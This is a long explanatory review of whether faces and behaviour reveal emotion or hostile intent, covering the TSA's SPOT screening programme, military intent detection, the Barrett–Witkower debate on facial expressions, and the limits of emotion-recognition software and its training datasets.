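# Scientific validity of inferring intent and emotion from appearance in security and military systems

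## How a face or a movement becomes a judgement of threat

Behaviour detection is the practice of watching people for outward signs of what they feel or plan to do, so that an officer, a soldier or a machine can pick out the dangerous ones. The signs come from a person's appearance, which here means anything a camera or an onlooker can observe, including face, posture, movement, sweat, clothing and things carried. The best-documented programme belongs to the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers. In 2007 it began posting specially trained officers at airports under the name Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). By 2012 about 3,000 of these officers worked at 176 airports.

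Airports are one of several settings for these systems. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025), a textbook on machines that process human emotion, describes border robots that analyse people's emotions and behaviour to decide who is a security risk. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Chinese firms at a Beijing trade fair showed police buyers cameras for assessing suspects' health, mental state and "risk level". Armies want the same ability at checkpoints and on patrol, and the US Army Research Laboratory published a report on the subject, *Remote Detection of Covert Tactical Adversarial Intent of Individuals in Asymmetric Operations* (Bornstein, Damarla and colleagues, 2010). Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The furthest extension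 would be to design one that chooses people by how they look or move.

### The chain of inference

All of these uses follow the same sequence. A sensor or an observer registers a movement. A person or a program then treats the movement as evidence of an emotion or of stress, the stress as evidence of deception or bad intent, and the intent as a threat. On that basis, someone searches, detains or shoots the person who made the movement.

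TSA taught its officers a theory that connects the steps. TSA's *Baseline and Behavior Analysis* (2018), a lesson plan for instructors, centers on fear of discovery. According to the lesson plan, a person who is deceiving others, or doing something that others might uncover, feels stress, fear or anxiety, which causes involuntary reactions that a trained observer can detect. The chapter headings of TSA's *SPOT Behavioral Indicator Reference Guide* (2013) follow the same progression, from stress factors to fear factors to deception factors to suicide bomber indicators.

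GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how officers scored passengers on these behavioural indicators, the listed signs that they treated as evidence. TSA's stated aim was to find "mal-intent". Two officers watched the queue, spending an average of less than 30 seconds on each passenger, and gave points for each sign. Passengers over the first threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and casual conversation, which together took 13 minutes on average. Officers referred passengers over the next threshold to the police, who could question, detain or arrest them.

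The military version has slightly different steps. *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues, 2008) describes them in a report for the Defense Department by members of JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. The soldier learns what is normal in a place, spots an anomaly, engages the person (by an interview, say), and then assesses "desire, intent, and decision to act". The panel found no scientific evidence that anyone could detect or infer future behaviour, including intent. Aftergood, whose Freedom of Information Act request led to the report's release, wrote in *Quest for Truth* (2021) that the problem was far from having a technological solution.

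Errors accumulate at each step from seeing a sign to judging someone a threat. Suppose, using invented figures that are probably too high, that an officer is right about the sign 90% of the time, and that each of the three readings that follow (this is fear, the fear comes from bad intent, the intent amounts to a threat) is right 80% of the time when the reading before it is right. All four steps are then right in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.46 of cases, a little under half.

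### A traveller who sweats and looks away

On the SPOT score sheet for airport checkpoints, which the US news site The Intercept (2015) obtained and published, sweaty palms earned a passenger one point. Avoiding eye contact with security staff earned another, according to extracts printed in The Independent, a British newspaper. A 40-year-old man with both signs would score two and be let through, because the limit was three. If he were also late for his flight and fidgeting, at one point each, he would have four points and officers would search him. If he then went stiff as they approached, "rigid posture" would add two, and six points would bring the police. A 56-year-old woman with the first four signs would lose a point for her age and be let through with three.

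That score does not distinguish an attacker from a man who ran to catch his plane. Each step in the process allows its own innocent explanations.

The officer can misread a sign. Palms that look sweaty may be wet with hand gel, and a traveller who looks away may be checking the departures board. Some signs are also defined so loosely that opposite behaviours count against the traveller. Lawyers at the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, found both "no or little direct eye contact" and "widely open staring eyes" in the same TSA material. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the indicators were subjective.

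People also sweat for reasons other than fear, including heat, fever, a heavy coat, some medicines and a run from the car park. TSA knew this and told officers to establish a "baseline" before each shift, a picture of how people at that checkpoint normally look and behave, taking into account the weather and any flight delays. The baseline accounts for a hot day, but does much less to account for one traveller with flu on a cool day. People look away because they are shy or tired, or because they grew up where staring at someone in authority is rude, and Keller-McNulty and colleagues concluded that culture confounds the detection of deception in general. The National Center for Border Security and Immigration (2009), a US research consortium, named gaze aversion and nervous gesturing among the cues on which human observers rely too heavily, although these cues do not discriminate.

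People can also feel an emotion without showing it on their faces. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people in a Belgian driving simulator rode in a simulated self-driving car that cornered and braked hard in some runs. They turned a knob from 0 to 10 to report their comfort moment by moment while a webcam recorded their faces. Reported comfort dropped sharply during cornering and braking. Software could analyse 24 of the faces. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction to the critical event, and eight of the other nine were labelled "happy". Fear was never the dominant label. The riders were uncomfortable in a simulator, and none pressed the emergency stop button, so the study doesn't show how a terrified person's face would react. A model that combined vehicle motion with skin conductance, which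 rises with sweating, tracked the riders' reports well. But according to the paper, skin conductance responds in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload, so an officer who sees a damp forehead can't tell the cause from the sweat alone.

Even if the man really is afraid, he may be afraid of flying, of missing a funeral, or of the officer. TSA's instructors taught that any uniformed officer is likely to raise a passenger's stress, and officers deliberately created these "stress points" by walking along the queue and talking to passengers. They had therefore caused some of the fear they scored. The man may even be hiding something, such as undeclared cigarettes or a trip his wife does not know about, without meaning anyone harm.

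A person can have bad intent without posing a threat. A man with cannabis in his sock intends to break the law but does not endanger the aircraft. Another may hate the airline and wish it harm but have neither a weapon nor a plan. This is why the JASON panel wanted to keep desire, intent and the decision to act separate.

The harm a mistake can do depends on the last step, from judging a threat to acting on it. At an airport, a traveller who is misread usually suffers a delay of about fifteen minutes and some indignity. At a military checkpoint, a soldier may have only a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, and sweat on a driver's face is no better evidence there than in an airport terminal. US rules of engagement define "hostile intent" as the threat of imminent use of force, a judgement about conduct and danger that does not depend on anyone's emotions.

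TSA's answer to most of this was that officers looked for clusters of signs. It told The Intercept that "no single behavior alone" would send a traveller to extra screening. Clusters help when the signs have separate causes, because several coincidences at once are less likely than one, but these signs often share a cause. TSA's example was fast blinking together with sweaty palms, trembling and quick breathing, and a person who dreads flying may well show all four. A former manager in the programme, who spoke anonymously and was clearly hostile to it, told The Intercept that "virtually every passenger will exhibit multiple 'behaviors'" on the sheet.

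An attacker may also give no sign at all, because he has rehearsed or because he believes he is doing right. TSA's training acknowledged that innocent people may show the signs and that a real terrorist may go unnoticed because he shows none. The chain of inference can also reach the right answer by luck, as when a bomber sweats only because his coat is heavy. A single arrest is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

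### Recording, naming, catching a lie, predicting an act

People who sell or defend these systems often conflate four tasks that need quite different evidence. The simplest is recording a physical change, such as a brow lowering, eyes turning left or skin growing damp. Anyone can check that record against the video or a sensor.

Naming an emotion goes beyond what the camera recorded. Psychologists call this a reverse inference, because it reasons from an effect (a scowl) back to a hidden cause (anger). *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a security agent who infers anger from a scowl, and sets out four conditions for such an inference. People in the given state must make the movement often (reliability) and rarely make it when they are not in that state (specificity). Both patterns must hold across studies, populations and cultures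 (generalisability). Evidence that does not depend on an observer's impression must also show that the person really was in that state (validity). Where any condition is unmet, Barrett and colleagues recommend describing only the movement, for example by recording a smile as a smile rather than as an expression of happiness.

Deception is different from emotion. *Unobtrusive Deception Detection*, a review of automated methods, defines deception as intentionally sending a message meant to create a false belief in someone else. A traveller standing silently in line has usually sent no message, so there may be no lie for an officer to detect, however nervous he looks. Even a calm, fluent answer may be false.

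Predicting an act is harder still, because the act has not happened yet. The person may change his mind, or an officer may stop him, and then nobody learns what he would have done. Keller-McNulty and colleagues assessed three related tasks separately and found weaker evidence for each in turn. DNA and iris scans can establish who somebody is. A polygraph examination about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, though they judged polygraphs useless for screening. They found no evidence that intent can be inferred. Good results on one of these tasks do not show that the next can be done.

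### The vocabulary of testing

An example helps explain a few terms used in the evidence. Suppose 100 volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint, and the trainers have secretly given 10 of them a dummy bomb. The officers flag 8 of the 10 carriers and 18 of the 90 others, or 26 people in total.

| Term | Meaning | In the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Independent knowledge of what a person really felt or intended, against which to score a judgement | The trainers' list of 10 names |
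| Construct validity | Whether a test measures the thing its makers say it measures | If 15 of the 18 innocent people flagged had just come in from the sun, the officers were largely measuring heat |
| Sensitivity | The share of real threats that a test flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Specificity | The share of harmless people that a test leaves alone | 72 of 90, or 80% |
| Base rate | How common real threats are among all the people screened | 10 of 100, or 10% |
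| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged people who are real threats | 8 of 26, or 31% |

Sensitivity, the chance that a threatening person shows a sign such as sweating, is easily confused with positive predictive value, the chance that a person who shows the sign is a threat. An officer deciding whether a sweating man is a threat needs the positive predictive value. If one traveller in ten is a threat and officers judge 80% of both threatening and harmless travellers correctly, more than two-thirds of the people they stop are harmless. Attackers are far rarer than one in ten, so the actual share of false alarms would be much higher.

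Construct validity depends on how a test is used, not only on the test itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on the testing of skills, takes that view from the psychologist Samuel Messick, along with the two main ways a test can go wrong. A test's scores may depend on something other than what it is supposed to measure, as when heat raises a harmless traveller's score. It may also leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, as when a list of nervous habits misses a calm attacker.

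According to Zhang, the manufacturer Tiandy told visitors in Beijing that a camera it had on show gives heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs with more than 90% accuracy after about ten seconds, and recommended it for the waiting areas outside interrogation rooms. Even if that figure is right, it applies only to the vital signs. Accurate readings could support one use that the company advertises, warning that a detainee is about to fall seriously ill, but they would not support a conclusion about guilt.

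Ground truth is the hardest of these to get. Laboratory experimenters know who is lying, but their volunteers have little to lose, whereas at a real checkpoint the stakes are high and hardly anyone knows the truth. A proposal for a national programme of deception research, posted online by NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a strong barrier to progress, since researchers can study high-stakes lies only when they know the truth. Without it, field programmes have tended to measure success by whatever they could count. Keller-McNulty and colleagues objected that the successes their briefers quoted had treated finding drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants as if it were finding covert combatants.

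## Whether faces reveal emotions

TSA's theory of behaviour detection depends on fear being visible. The belief that emotions show, and that a trained observer can tell them apart, owes much to the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who began studying faces in the 1960s. Barrett and colleagues report that FBI and TSA agents learned to find terrorists by looking for the facial expressions described in his basic emotion theory.

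### Six emotions and a matching task

Basic emotion theory holds that humans evolved a small number of emotions, each with its own function, bodily changes and mainly facial signals. Ekman's usual list had six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) describe a consensus among theorists on at least five of these, all but surprise. If the signals are inherited, as the theory claims, people everywhere should make and understand them.

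In basic emotion theory, each emotion has a prototype, a typical set of movements, but real expressions vary around it, so an angry person need not scowl. Basic-emotion researchers attribute larger departures to "display rules" (social conventions about which feelings one may show), deliberate suppression or local "dialects". This makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can explain a calm face on a frightened man as the result of a display rule. For security purposes, the reason for the calm face hardly matters, because an officer needs the prototype to be both reliable and specific.

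Charles Darwin described the prototypes in 1872, before the research began, working from photographs by the French physician Duchenne and drawings by the anatomist Charles Bell. Barrett and colleagues point out that he stipulated, rather than discovered, which face went with which emotion.

The evidence that persuaded many psychologists came from a matching task. An experimenter collects photographs of people posing the six faces and keeps the clearest. A participant then sees one photograph and picks the best word from a short list, or hears a brief story (a boy's dog has died) and picks the photograph that fits. If far more people give the expected answer than guessing would produce, the experimenter concludes that they recognise the emotion. Ekman and his colleagues took this task to remote communities in the Pacific, including the Fore of Papua New Guinea, where most of the 189 adults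 and 130 children they tested gave the expected answers. A 2002 meta-analysis pooled 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures, and found that agreement was strong when people judged faces from their own culture and moderate when they judged others. Even in favourable conditions, agreement is well short of perfect. Normal adults score about 80% on what may be the most standard set of posed photographs, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*.

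### Writing down a face without naming a feeling

In 1978, Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a method for describing facial movements without inferring their causes. It divides visible movement into numbered action units, each tied to a muscle or a small group of muscles. Raising the inner corners of the eyebrows is unit 1, lowering the brows is unit 4, and pulling up the corners of the lips is unit 12. Coders watch a video and record which units are active and how strongly. Training takes many weeks, and agreement between expert coders on individual units approaches .80, where 1 would be perfect.

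A FACS record of a broad smile therefore contains only the codes "6 + 12". Translating those codes into "happy" requires a separate list of which combinations are supposed to express which emotion. One such list, EMFACS, is based on FACS, but the care that went into FACS does not make the list correct. Raised eyebrows (1 + 2) belong to the predicted faces for both fear and surprise. The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt also saw people in various societies briefly raise their eyebrows to greet a friend, flirt, say thank you or say yes. A coder would record 1 + 2 in each case.

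The table below gives the predicted face for each emotion and two measures of agreement about it, both from Barrett and colleagues. For the first, Ekman asked Fore people to show how their faces would look if they were in various stories. Then 34 American students watched videotapes of nine of these people and chose from six emotion words, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. For the second, speakers of several languages looked at faces close to the predicted ones and wrote down any word they liked.

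| Emotion | Predicted movements (action units) | Fore poses: students chose the intended word | Free answers: viewers gave the expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Brows lowered, upper lids raised, lids and lips tightened (4, 5, 7, 23) | 51% | 40% |
| Disgust | Upper lip raised (10) | 46% | 25% |
| Fear | Brows and upper lids raised (1, 2, 5), or upper lids raised and lips stretched (5, 20) | 18% | 35% |
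| Happiness | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up (6, 12) | 73% | 49% |
| Sadness | Inner brows raised and drawn down, lip corners lowered, plus one further unit (1, 4, 15, with 11 or 17) | 68% | 37% |
| Surprise | Brows and upper lids raised, jaw dropped (1, 2, 5, 26) | 27% | 32% |

One version of the fear face differs from the surprise face only by a dropped jaw. The American students did no better than chance at recognising either emotion in the Fore poses. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a recent review, nevertheless repeats the usual account of this experiment, that Americans recognised the poses "with high accuracy". That is fair for smiles and frowns but not for fear, the emotion that TSA's officers were looking for.

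### How often the predicted face appears

Both columns of that table concern what people think an emotion looks like. Much of Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review concerns how faces move when someone actually feels the emotion. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Two of its five authors, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, listed their own earlier papers among those that had treated posed faces as emotions. The review used thresholds from researchers sympathetic to the idea of basic emotions: agreement of 70% or more counts as strong, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

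The evidence for reliability was weak at best. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a film clip or experience a small event, report what they feel and have their faces coded. The psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled 47 such studies with 3,599 participants and found the predicted face, or part of it, on 19% of the occasions when people had the emotion, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. For anger, Barrett puts the figure at about 25%, so roughly three in four angry people don't scowl. They might cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. In an earlier, smaller version of the analysis, the predicted faces appeared more often than chance for every emotion except fear.

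Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, refined the estimate. When they counted only complete expressions coded with FACS, the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression was .13, or about one occasion in eight. Counting partial expressions as well raised it to .23. The average correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of its predicted expression was .30, where 1 is a perfect match. The link was closest for disgust and loosest for surprise. Results varied considerably between samples, so an average may not describe any particular group well.

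People in individual studies often did not make the face associated with the emotion they reported. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes a study in which people watched the scene in *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson comes through the door with an axe. Of the 14 who reported only disgust, one made the disgust face. None of the 11 who reported surprise made the surprise face. Both of the two who reported fear made the fear face, though two people are too few to support a conclusion. Field studies had similar results. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won their matches, only eight produced a Duchenne smile, the full smile with raised cheeks that many psychologists took to be the mark of real happiness. All eight were interacting with other people at the time. In a second group, 25 of 119 produced it. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a commentary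 on the research into this smile, found no single study that clearly showed it to signal felt happiness and nothing else.

Specificity is the condition that matters most to anyone stopping strangers, but it is mostly unknown because few studies report how often a facial expression appears when the emotion is absent. The available results are poor. When experimenters held down the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry, 24% made the anger face and 54% made the surprise face. When the babies faced a masked stranger, 13% made the fear face and 37% made the joy face. These results may not apply to travellers, and experimenters can only assume what a baby feels. But babies can't follow display rules, so politeness doesn't explain the mismatch.

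At the time of the review, no published study had measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during an emotion, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on generalisability. People blind from birth offer another test, because they cannot have copied faces by sight. Their faces generally moved much as sighted people's did, which supporters of the theory cite in its favour, but the predicted expressions appeared with weak reliability at best in both groups.

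More studies alone would not establish validity, because no instrument can confirm that a person is angry. Researchers rely instead on what volunteers report, or on their own assumption that, for example, a snake causes fear. Bodily measures don't settle the question, since an angry person's skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Even in a laboratory, then, researchers can't be sure what a volunteer feels, which makes all the percentages above less certain. If some volunteers misreported their feelings, the true link between facial movements and emotions could be stronger than the studies suggest.

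### What a list of answers does to the result

People agree well about faces that rarely appear partly because the matching task limits them to a list of six emotion words. Someone who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled, or as if he had a stomach ache, has to choose "angry". When viewers had other options, in studies that Barrett and colleagues describe, they called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" and gasping faces "pained" if the accompanying stories suggested those readings.

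Giving people a list of options also lets them choose the expected answer without recognising the emotion. Someone who can tell only whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant will still match a story about anger to a scowl rather than a smile, and be scored as recognising anger. For decades, most studies included only one pleasant emotion, happiness, so smiles were nearly impossible to get wrong. People also work by elimination, choosing words they have not yet used, and they learn the expected pairings over the trials. Participants in such tasks have even shown high agreement when matching made-up signals to invented emotions.

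When people in cities describe the emotion in a face in their own words instead of choosing from a list, agreement falls to moderate for posed faces and weak for spontaneous ones. Ekman objected that facial expressions did not evolve to represent particular words, and that free answers are awkward to score because somebody has to decide whether "grieving" counts as "sad". Researchers usually accept synonyms, so the scoring problem can explain only part of the drop.

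Agreement on the expected labels drops further in small societies. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea gave the expected words for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and disgust no more often than chance. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, 44% called the smile happy and 65% called the scowl angry, but they also used "angry" for the frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces. Asked to match a photograph to a story, the Hadza did well mainly when the wrong photograph differed from the right one in pleasantness. Those who had some schooling or spoke some Swahili did better than the others. Of 27 Hadza with little outside contact, only 12 reliably matched the gasping face to a story about fear.

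Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman in the early fieldwork among the Fore, later wrote that when a participant said something like "she is just looking" or "he is stupid", the researchers asked for an emotion word instead. Some people describe a face by what the person is doing or is about to do, rather than by what the person feels. The Trobriand Islanders consistently took the wide-eyed gasping face, Ekman's fear face, as a threat. A soldier who had learned Ekman's photographs would think a man making that face was frightened, while a Trobriand Islander would think he was about to attack.

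Differences also appear between large industrial societies. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, another recent review, reports that people in East Asian cultures often identify fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than people in Western ones. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* found that Japanese volunteers were physically able to make all the standard expressions when copying photographs. When they had only a scenario to act out, the intended emotion was the clearest one in their faces only for happiness and surprise.

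### Six hundred photographs of actors

If ordinary volunteers pose stereotypes, professional actors with a detailed situation to play might do better. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues (2021) used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given actors short scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The scenarios described events and mostly left the actor to work out the feeling.

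The researchers first asked 839 people to read the scenarios without the photographs and rate how strongly each would evoke 13 emotions. They assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion. Three trained coders then coded every face in FACS by hand, because automated coding kept getting certain action units wrong. To compare two faces, the researchers doubled the number of action units the faces shared and divided by the total from adding the number of units in each face. An actor who lowered his brows, tightened his lids and parted his lips (4, 7, 25) would share two units with the predicted anger face (4, 5, 7, 23) and score 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57.

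Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability and specificity. None of the 13 emotions met the theory's standard of being strong on both. The researchers also used a computer to group the scenarios by their ratings, choosing the number of groups that made the faces within each group most alike. This produced 80 groups rather than 13. Among the more consistent groups, only one resembled a predicted face, the one for fear, and another looked like a blend of fear and surprise. Some of this consistency may be due to chance, because ten of the 12 most consistent groups held only two to four photographs each.

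In a second stage, which tested the effect of context, 842 people rated the faces alone and another 845 rated each face together with its scenario. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* reports that the two sets of ratings did not reliably match. Most of the meaning came from the scenario. An officer can learn more about a man's mood from knowing that his flight has just been cancelled than from seeing him scowl.

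These results don't show what felt emotion looks like, because the actors were performing. A defender of Ekman could add that good actors avoid clichés and that a photographer making a book picks interesting faces over typical ones. But the actors were trying to be understood, which should have favoured clear signals. Fear did comparatively well here, which is a little surprising given how badly it did in studies of real feeling. People may know how to perform a fearful face that they seldom make when they are afraid.

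### The case for the other side

Several psychologists think Barrett's side has understated the evidence. In the most direct reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy argue from Durán and Fernández-Dols's own figures that the reported association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in that field and personality research. They also object to some choices behind the meta-analysis, including the exclusion of studies that follow the same person across different moments.

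A study of competitive tennis lends some support to the objection about excluded studies. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* compared how strongly players felt after each point with how strongly they expressed it. Within individual players, the correlation was .58 for positive feelings after won points and .64 for negative feelings after lost ones, about twice the average in the meta-analysis. Each extra step on the scale of positive feeling roughly doubled the odds of an observed positive expression. But the study distinguished only positive from negative emotions, and tennis players have little reason to hide their feelings after a point.

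Other researchers have replaced the six faces with many more. In the best-known study of this kind, published in *Nature*, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used machine learning to identify 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries (abstract reprinted on a science blog by Bownds, 2020). They also identified the situation in each video, such as a wedding or a sporting competition. Each expression went with its own set of situations, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions are neither arbitrary nor invented separately by each culture. But the study did not measure what anyone felt, and people can smile at a wedding without feeling happy.

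A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from viewers in North America, Europe and Japan, along with the viewers' own reports of what they felt. Facial movement predicted at least 12 of the 21 dimensions of feeling in those reports, despite "massive individual differences in experience". The same movements tended to go with the same feelings across cultures, though their intensity often differed in Japan. This is probably the strongest evidence that faces carry information about particular feelings. But the result comes from pooling tens of thousands of reactions, and predictions that hold at that scale can still often be wrong about individual viewers.

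Perception studies have also become more detailed. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* identifies 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings, and 12 English concepts corresponded to their translations in all six countries studied. Those 12 include anger and fear, but also concentration, boredom, tiredness and pain, which a screener could easily see in passengers checking in for an early flight.

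The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, defending basic emotion theory against Alan Fridlund and James Russell in Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, accepted that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They shifted the theory's emphasis to combinations of face, voice, gaze, posture and touch. Barrett and colleagues agree that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and they reject the idea that facial movements are meaningless. The dispute continues, but a recent review, *Faking It Isn't Making It*, cites both the 2019 review and the 2023 reply to support the conclusion that certain faces accompany certain emotions more often than chance, though the relationship is weak and variable. The review argues that research needs more spontaneous faces and fewer posed ones.

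### One scowling stranger

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a correlation of .30 is large. It may well be large for a theory of emotion, but it is small for a judgement about one person. If felt and shown intensity both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .30 puts about 60% of people on the same side of the average for both, compared with 50% by chance. The tennis players' figures would give about 70%, but they came from comparing each player with himself across points, and a screener has no earlier observations of a traveller he has never seen before.

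Even if an observer correctly records that a man in an airport queue is scowling, the probability that he is angry depends on how often angry people scowl (about 25%), how many people in the queue are angry, and how often the others scowl. Most studies leave out the last figure, so the values used for it here are assumptions. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 travellers are angry and that 5% of the rest scowl for some other reason, such as difficulty reading the departures board. Then 25 angry travellers and 45 others are scowling, and the probability that the man is angry is 36%. If 10% of the rest scowl, it drops to 22%.

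The defenders are right in the sense that both results are higher than the 10% one would assume without looking at him. But in both cases he is still probably not angry. The absence of a scowl is even less informative. On the first set of figures, it lowers the chance of anger from 10% to about 8%.

Data like Cowen and Keltner's could support conclusions about crowds. An airport that compared thousands of faces before and after it shortened a queue might learn something about the average mood, provided that nothing else about the light, the heat or the passengers had changed, but it could not tell which passengers were angry. The sceptics' data don't show that a friend who knows a man's habits and what happened to him that morning would misjudge his mood, because the friend has context that a face alone lacks. They also don't rule out cruder judgements. Viewers in several cultures told pleasant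 faces from unpleasant ones more consistently than they named emotions, so "he doesn't look happy" is a safer inference than "he is afraid".

According to Keltner and Cordaro's revised theory, people express emotions through face, voice, gaze, posture and touch as these unfold together. A screener applying the theory would have to observe more than the faces in Ekman's photographs, but TSA officers looked at each passenger only briefly, before most had spoken.

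## What emotion-recognition software measures

Emotion-recognition software automates the screener's task of labelling the emotion on a face. Most benchmarks use Ekman's six emotions, usually with "neutral" added. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) surveys 167 studies and distinguishes recognising the expression a face displays from inferring a state that nobody can observe directly, such as felt emotion, pain or depression. The survey covers displayed expressions, but it lists security, surveillance and lie detection among the applications, and security officers want to know about the hidden state.

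### From a video frame to a label

The driving-simulator study described earlier, in which software found almost no sign of the riders' discomfort, used a fairly typical system. A webcam above the monitor recorded 30 frames a second. A program called RetinaFace searched each frame for a face and marked five landmarks on it: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Van Elburg and colleagues then rotated and scaled the image until those points lay close to standard positions, and cropped it to 112 by 112 pixels.

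That square went into a neural network trained on thousands of labelled photographs, which gave every frame a confidence score for each of seven categories. On the harshest ride, with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, the scores for all 24 riders came to 92% neutral, 3% happy, 2% sad and 0.2% afraid.

Emotion-recognition software that performs well in published tests may not do so with a new camera. The researchers also tried a second network, PAtt-lite, which had reached state-of-the-art scores on several benchmarks. It labelled every face neutral, both in the simulator and in webcam footage of someone deliberately making very expressive faces.

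Some systems first detect the action units of Ekman and Friesen's coding system and then derive the emotion from those, which gives the user something to check. *Facial-R1* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in words, to list the action units in a face, reason from them and name an emotion. In training, the model earned one reward for listing the right units and another for reaching the "correct" emotion, which the paper defines as the one that matches the annotation. The model therefore learns to write an argument that ends at the annotator's label. The units may be accurate, but the training does not test whether a lowered brow came from anger.

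### Where the right answers come from

Early collections of labelled faces showed people posing on request. For JAFFE, published in 1998, ten Japanese women performed six expressions. In the 2010s researchers began collecting faces from film scenes and web searches for emotion words, and hired annotators to label them. Two widely used collections are AffectNet, with about 300,000 hand-labelled photographs, and RAF-DB, with nearly 30,000 photographs annotated by 40 people.

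AffectNet's annotators labeled each face by choosing from a list of words, much like the participants in Ekman's matching task. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) puts the average agreement between them at around 60%. Machine-learning papers still call the final label "ground truth", although nobody asked the people in the pictures what they felt.

"Accuracy" means the share of faces for which the software returns the annotators' label. If a waitress smiles at a customer she can't stand, annotators will probably label the photograph "happy", and software that returns "happy" is counted as correct. The confidence score has the same limitation. At best, a score of 0.9 for "happy" means that annotators would label about nine in ten such faces "happy". In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that high confidence is no evidence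 that a system has recovered what an emotion meant to the person having it, and concludes that this person should have the final say. The conclusion also depends on the paper's explicit moral premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover.

In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) classified 46.5% of a sample from AffectNet and 35.3% of a sample from RAF-DB as posed, although the web photographs in these datasets were supposed to be more natural than posed ones. The samples contained 381 and 380 images respectively, with equal numbers for each emotion label. Khan and Stinson counted a smile as posed if the lip corners rose and the lips parted but the cheeks did not lift. For other faces, they looked for a recognisable actor, a plain single-colour background, or a person staring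 straight at the camera under what looked like studio lighting.

Both figures are rough. The rule for smiles relies on the Duchenne smile, which has proved an unreliable sign of real happiness, and people can also pose outdoors. Both collections contain far more "happy" faces than any other kind, so percentages from a sample balanced across emotions don't apply to the whole collection. Even if the true share of posed faces were half as large, the networks would still have learned partly from posed expressions and would then be used on people who aren't posing.

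The distinction between posed and spontaneous expressions matters because posed ones are easier to classify. *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader* (Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss, 2019) found that FaceReader, a leading commercial program, correctly classified 80% of a standardised set of expressions. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) reported that less was known about how such products compared, particularly on spontaneous faces.

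### Scores against what people felt

A few research groups have collected both people's reports of their own feelings and labels of their facial expressions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes*, recorded the faces and eye movements of 121 volunteers as they watched short video clips chosen to arouse particular emotions. The volunteers rated their own feelings after watching. Separately, a program and four specialists labelled the expressions on the recorded faces. The resulting 1,303 recordings each have one label for the feeling and one for the expression.

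A network that used only the face matched the expression label in 47% of recordings and the felt emotion in 30%. Adding eye-tracker data raised those figures to 51% and 34%. The face carries some information about feeling, since the face-only network scored 26% on felt emotion when each of the seven categories counted equally, against 14% for guessing. Eye movements alone did about as well as the face.

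The way the recordings were labelled makes the gap between 47% and 30% hard to interpret. The researchers kept the program's expression label whenever it agreed with the felt emotion, and consulted the specialists only when it did not. This makes the two sets of labels more alike and probably hides some of the gap. But labels that come partly from a program may be easier for another program to match, which would exaggerate the gap. The networks were also trained on only about 1,000 recordings, and more would probably improve their results on both tasks.

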